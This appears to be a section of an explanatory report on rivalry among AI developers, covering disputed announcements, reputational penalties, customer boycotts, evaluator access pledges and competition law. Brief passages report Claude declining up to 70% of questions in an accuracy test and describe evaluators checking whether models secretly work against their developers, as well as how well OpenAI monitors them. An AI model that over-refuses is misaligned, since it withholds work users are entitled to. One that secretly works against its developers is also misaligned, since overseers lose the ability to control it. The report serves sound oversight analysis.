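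OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) on July 19. Google DeepMind, whose solutions the IMO's own markers had graded, brought its announcement forward to July 21, and Harmonic waited until July 28. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted by Willison, said pointedly that his company had "respected the IMO Board's original request" and published only after getting permission.

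Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that OpenAI had been in touch with only one IMO organiser, who asked it to wait until the closing ceremony was over, and that it had done so. In a later statement he described this person as a board member. One of the contest's coordinators, who help to mark the papers, reportedly said that OpenAI's announcement came before the ceremony had ended, while *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places it just after the ceremony and before the party. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives a second-hand account of one coordinator's impression that the jury and coordinators generally thought the announcement "rude and inappropriate".

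OpenAI was plainly in a hurry, since the result would have been just as valid nine days later. Poor communication is also a plausible explanation, because OpenAI was not among the companies working with the organisers and may never have received the request about July 28. The wrong would be deliberate only if OpenAI knew the agreed date and ignored it, and no public evidence shows that it did. OpenAI also published the model's proofs, so others could check its claim.

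The companies that had waited were still at a disadvantage. A common release date removes the reward for being first. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom* describes a similar policy at some scientific journals, which now promise to publish work even if a competitor has just published first. A journal can keep that promise on its own, but the IMO's date stopped working once a single company outside the agreement released early.

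### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had not known about. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder.

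The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to the eWeek article *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, it began with a modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with 10 problems "listed as open", which was true. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that all of them had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Weil deleted his post after Bloom's reply, and Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

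This looks like haste rather than deceit. Weil, a vice-president, would have risked his reputation by knowingly making a claim that Bloom, the website's owner, could disprove within hours. One message to Bloom beforehand would have prevented the mistake. But the mistake favored OpenAI, and several colleagues who might have caught it spread it. It also briefly took credit from the mathematicians who had solved the problems years before. The accurate version was still good news for OpenAI, since finding forgotten proofs in old journals is useful.

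### Anthropic and the Copenhagen group

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Such a system might one day be used to edit genes, as CRISPR is. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching databases of genetic sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the "Claude-led discovery of a molecular machine", and shares in gene-editing companies fell, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

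Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier, but had not published it. They had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it. Mestre told The Irish Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

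Anthropic denied it, saying that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and that Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier researchers identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claim concerned the pattern beside the gene.

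Claude could have found the system without Mestre's help. The sequences were in databases, and the agents went through more than 200,000 enzymes, so they might well have come across something a small group had noticed earlier. Scientists often make the same discovery independently.

Anthropic's denial covers the obvious ways the findings could have leaked, but outsiders can't check it. It is also broader than the company's own rules would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic changed the terms for personal accounts so that it could train on conversations if the user left a setting on, but it continued to exclude business customers by default. It is therefore important to know which kind of account the Copenhagen group used, and with which settings. Anthropic could also publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, which its report left out.

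Mestre's allegation of misuse is unproven and has been denied. There is a stronger case that Anthropic acted hastily, because it announced the system before anyone knew what it does and before other scientists had reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said that they did not demonstrate gene editing. Amodei had been careful to write that Anthropic only "suspected" a new mechanism, but the headlines drew more on the word "discovery". Anthropic could not have cited a paper on the Copenhagen work because none existed, but it might have heard about the work by asking a few specialists before the announcement.

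Mathematicians made similar complaints that autumn, after OpenAI said its AI had solved a famous old problem. The Irish Times mentions a leading mathematician who said he had been using the company's AI for some time to work towards a solution. His complaint is weaker than Mestre's, because many people work on famous problems and many of them now use ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms for personal accounts allow it to train on conversations unless the user opts out, so ideas could in principle have reached the model that way. To support a claim that this happened, he would need to find a step in OpenAI's proof that he had typed into ChatGPT and never published, and that other people would have been unlikely to think of.

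## When reputation restrains a developer and when it fails

If a mathematician could prove that OpenAI's model had learned a step of its proof from his private chats, other scientists would probably stop typing unpublished ideas into ChatGPT. Fear of losing business this way can restrain a company where the law doesn't. Economists use the term reputational penalty for what a company loses because customers, staff, investors or partners trust it less, apart from any fine or damages.

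### When the penalty outweighs the gain

Suppose cheating brings a company a one-time gain, G, but costs it L in every later year because people trust it less. Money next year is worth less to the company than money now, so it multiplies next year's loss by a weight, d, between 0 and 1, the following year's by d², and so on. The future losses together are worth L × (d + d² + d³ + ...), which equals L × d/(1 − d). Cheating isn't worthwhile if G is at most that amount.

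If cheating gains a company 10 now and loses it 2 in every later year, the choice depends on how much weight the company gives each year relative to the year before. At a weight of 0.9, it expects to lose 18 and holds back. At 0.8, it expects to lose only 8, so it cheats. The break-even weight is about 0.83. A company that is short of money tends to have a low weight because it may not exist next year unless it wins the next customer or funding round.

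Now suppose that the more patient company also sees a 20% chance each year that the race will end, after which its reputation won't matter. Next year's loss counts only if the race is still going, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the future losses are worth about 5. The company now cheats, although its gain, its patience and the public's anger are the same as before. It would do so even if it were wrong about the race. Askell and colleagues similarly write that very fast progress, even without a sudden leap by one developer, could make AI development resemble a game that companies play only once, because regulation and lawsuits would come too late.

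The calculation so far assumes that everyone finds out at once and never forgives. Any of three changes would be enough to make the patient company cheat, because each reduces the expected loss below the gain of 10. If the truth takes eight years to come out, as it did with Facebook's interception of Snapchat traffic, the loss of 18 shrinks to about 7.7 in today's terms. If the truth comes out immediately but people forgive the company after seven years, the loss is about 9.4. If the chance of exposure is below 56%, the expected loss is less than 10.

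### Who inflicts the penalty

The size of the yearly loss depends on whether the people a company deals with care about what it did. The best evidence comes from finance, where *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how share prices moved when British regulators announced that they had punished a company.

Between 2001 and early 2011, these regulators normally said nothing until they had finished an investigation. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct, the fine and any compensation in a single announcement. British shareholders also rarely sue, so investors had little reason to expect further payments. In American cases, the news usually comes out over several years through rumours, charges and lawsuits, which makes the effect harder to measure.

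Armour and colleagues had 40 clean cases after dropping those that had leaked to the press or coincided with other news about the company. They compared each share price over three days with what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. They then subtracted the fine and compensation, and counted the rest as damage to reputation. The averages, as a share of each company's value, were:

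| Whom the company harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Fine and compensation | Loss of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | 1.41% |

The average loss of reputation was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation combined. But companies that had harmed third parties, people they don't trade with, had no measurable loss. Armour and colleagues explain that customers and investors will offer worse terms to a company that has cheated them, but have no reason to do so when it has harmed strangers. In a summary on VoxEU, an economics site, they conclude that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

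Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a real loss of around 2%. Most of the third-party offences were also dull, such as failing to report share trades or breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and sabotaging a competitor might make people angrier. When the researchers added messier cases, bringing the sample to 80, the fall in share price for harm to customers and investors shrank to 1.32% and became less certain, while the figure for third parties stayed close to zero.

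A rival is often a third party to a developer's dealings with its customers. OpenAI's customers lose nothing if it takes a competitor's secrets, and they may get a better product. Academics who study a model without paying much for it are third parties too, although a company that silences one may be hiding a fault from its customers. Employees are not third parties, because they sell their work to the company and can take it elsewhere. Neither are rivals that trade with each other, as Anthropic does with SpaceX.

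If the British result carries over to AI, cheating staff and business partners should badly damage a developer's reputation, while harming a rival or researcher it doesn't need should damage it only slightly.

### Staff and critics

OpenAI's exit terms fit this prediction. The company dropped its threat to former employees' equity about a week after Vox exposed it. People still working there held the same kind of equity and could easily have found jobs at a rival. Anthropic soon began removing its own non-disparagement terms, possibly because of OpenAI's embarrassment.

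The penalty came quickly once the terms became public, but by then they had been secret for five years. OpenAI also gave up little by backing down, since it says it had never carried out the threat. Its lawyers may have doubted that the terms would hold up in court, which would have been reason enough to drop them.

The non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed, by contrast, neither worked for the company nor had much to sell it. At least one senior employee, Joshua Achiam, objected to the subpoenas. Apart from that and some bad press, there is no public sign that they hurt OpenAI. The company completed the restructuring that the groups had opposed and went on to raise more money. It may have lost goodwill that will matter when it next needs support from such groups, but that is hard to measure.

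### Customers and the Pentagon deal

Customers reacted much more strongly when OpenAI made its deal with the Defense Department. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, 2026, after refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its agreement hours later. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

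The next day, American users' deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, compared with a usual daily change of 9%, according to Tech Digest, citing the research company Sensor Tower. New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and it became the most popular iPhone app. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

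These percentages are large partly because they compare one day with another, and they don't show how many people left. App Store rankings reflect new downloads, not total users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users after the backlash, according to *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*, from the marketing site ContentGrip. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI by the third quarter, but its new models would explain that at least as well as the weekend backlash in February.

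A ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, so roughly 830,000 subscribers would have had to leave for a year for the boycott to cost OpenAI as much revenue as the contract could bring. That is only a third of one percent of its daily mobile users, but most people use the free version, and many who delete an app in anger probably reinstall it later.

The boycott is also weak evidence that customers punish harm to a rival, because people on social media who wanted to drop ChatGPT objected to the military deal itself. Critics' warnings about surveillance may have led some users to see themselves as possible victims, which would put them in the British study's category of customers who felt wronged.

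Anthropic's own conduct that week makes the customers' judgment look less careful. Days earlier, according to Axios, it had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, yet its downloads soared. A public quarrel with the government is much easier to follow than a revised safety policy, so a developer may improve its reputation more through one visible refusal than through years of keeping to its own rules.

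### Investors and regulators

Distrust costs a company most just before it lists its shares, because it is about to sell many of them at one price. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. For a company of that value, the average loss for harming customers or investors would be about $46 billion. That estimate is probably too high, since Armour and colleagues found smaller losses at larger companies.

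Anthropic's listing raised a record amount five months after Andrew Ng and others objected to the company's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, and two months after the Copenhagen biologists complained about its enzyme announcement. The shares might have sold for more without these disputes, but investors evidently didn't regard them as serious. The fall in Alphabet's shares when Shazeer and Jumper left suggests that investors may care more about losing staff.

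Regulators can punish harm to strangers, which customers and investors mostly ignore. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth before safety. These are allegations, and they concern danger to the public more than the wrong done to Hugging Face.

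Regulators have limited time, and neither an injured rival nor an academic who loses access to a model is likely to be a top priority. The rival usually has its own lawyers. The academic doesn't, but her case is small and she may still have some ties to the company.

### What makes rivals hold back together

Rivals can also restrain each other by agreement or habit. Askell and colleagues give five factors that make this more likely. They were writing about companies that cut corners on safety, but the reasoning applies equally to companies that harm each other:

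- **High trust:** each company is confident that the other will hold back.
- **Shared upside:** both do well if both hold back.
- **Low exposure:** a company that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats a restrained rival doesn't gain much.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if neither holds back.

In the earlier example of two firms that could sabotage each other, attacking was better by 0.32 whatever the other firm did, so even a firm that fully trusted its rival not to attack gained by attacking.

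Suppose the firms expect to meet again, and that retaliation and lost trust reduce the reward for attacking a restrained rival from 5.32 to 4.5. That is less than the 5 each firm gets if both hold back, so holding back is worthwhile for a firm that sees at least a 39% chance that the other will do the same. If mutual sabotage also became more destructive and left each firm with 4.3 instead of 4.52, a 17% chance would be enough.

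Trust between companies can grow or collapse quickly because each company's confidence depends on what it sees the other do. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend openness and some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding doesn't start a feud. They also warn that vague promises are hard to enforce because nobody can tell when a company has broken them.

For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets these conditions, and it hasn't publicly said that any rival does.

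Agreements in other industries have worked better when a regulator backed them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and researchers generally consider it more successful than a similar scheme among chemical companies. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear regulator may explain the difference, because it can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

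### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced its mistakes but made it less useful.

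Each company had allowed a direct competitor to publish its faults, so this was more than an announcement. But neither risked much. The models were already on sale, so either company could have tested the other's without an invitation, though probably not with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

The exchange did little to reduce the rivalry elsewhere. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude the same month but promised to keep allowing safety tests. Developers have since found it easier to cooperate against outsiders, for example by sharing warnings about distillation.

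### The pledge to admit evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

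Before then, a developer could control even what evaluators wrote. When METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had refused to approve anything, though the requirement doesn't show that OpenAI changed the findings.

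Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them. OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ a good deal:

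| Developer and assessor | What the assessor examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Models, safety practices and handling of risk | Anthropic can't block publication, but can ask METR to remove customer data, legal advice and details of model design |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential material |
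| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | METR sets its priorities within the access agreed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and says that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that they don't have employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

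Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. An engineer who wanted to report a problem quietly would probably not use this channel.

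OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential. OpenAI also can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, which is an improvement on METR's terms in June.

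Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It also reports, and OpenAI concedes, that METR will get less than it asked for in its October proposal.

The pledge has changed conduct at Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, at OpenAI. OpenAI's reasons are less clear. The California lawsuit probably didn't cause its agreements, though it was only days old and ITPro describes OpenAI as under political pressure. Such agreements take weeks to negotiate, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated three days before OpenAI's own announcement. Anthropic's example and the accord are likelier causes. Anthropic's October arrangement gave critics something concrete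 to compare OpenAI's with, which makes a vague promise harder to water down.

The evaluators, however, will examine models and safety work, not whether a new recruit brought a rival's files or whether the company's lawyers are harassing its critics. The pledge improves the treatment of a few outside researchers, but protects rivals only as far as it makes developers less suspicious of one another.

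### What competition law allows

Developers often say that competition law stops them from cooperating more. In the legal study *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) agrees that fear of the law can discourage useful cooperation even when the fear is exaggerated. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines explaining when competitors could work together. Anthropic asked that year for new guidance on safety work, and Felstead suggests either such guidance or a law that protects such work.

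The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Testing each other's models or reporting accidents to each other takes nothing away from customers, as long as the companies don't also exchange prices and product plans. A joint pause in development is riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less.

An agreement between OpenAI and xAI not to recruit each other's researchers would be even riskier. It would reduce disputes over trade secrets, but it would repeat the no-poach pacts that cost Apple and Google hundreds of millions of dollars.

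Developers could much more safely promise not to ask job candidates for a former employer's files, or to subpoena critics only for what a case requires, because neither promise would restrict honest competition. No group of developers has publicly made either promise, and competition law is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Punishing a rival that cheats

Developers can also punish a competitor's misconduct themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a model much like the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han later ran with volunteers. In both, careless developers move faster but risk losing everything even if they win.

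When carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, developers who imitate whoever does best end up careful if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, carelessness is better even for the two developers together. In between, they end up careless, though both would be better off if both were careful.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Han and colleagues find that this doesn't help here. This is probably because the careless developer takes the lead in the first round, and a rival that then copies it matches its speed but stays behind.

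Punishment can work where copying fails. In the model, a careful developer slows down a careless one, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but loses some speed itself. If the punishment is severe enough and the prize large enough, careful developers win out throughout the middle range. But punishment can hold back progress where the risk is low and speed would benefit everyone. Rewarding careful rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge with them, avoids this drawback under some conditions.

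In the model, everyone can see who was careless, and only careful developers punish. Real companies rarely have such clear evidence, and any of them can call an attack a punishment. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company may use a cyberattack, for example, to slow a competitor for bad reasons. xAI presented its trade secrets suit as a response to theft, while OpenAI called it harassment. Companies that punish a rival jointly also take on a legal risk that a company acting alone usually doesn't.

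OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models from Cursor is probably the closest public example of such punishment among AI developers. Musk's admission under oath made the evidence unusually good. OpenAI says the threat led to a stricter contract, but outsiders can't check whether it has changed what SpaceX does with the models' answers.
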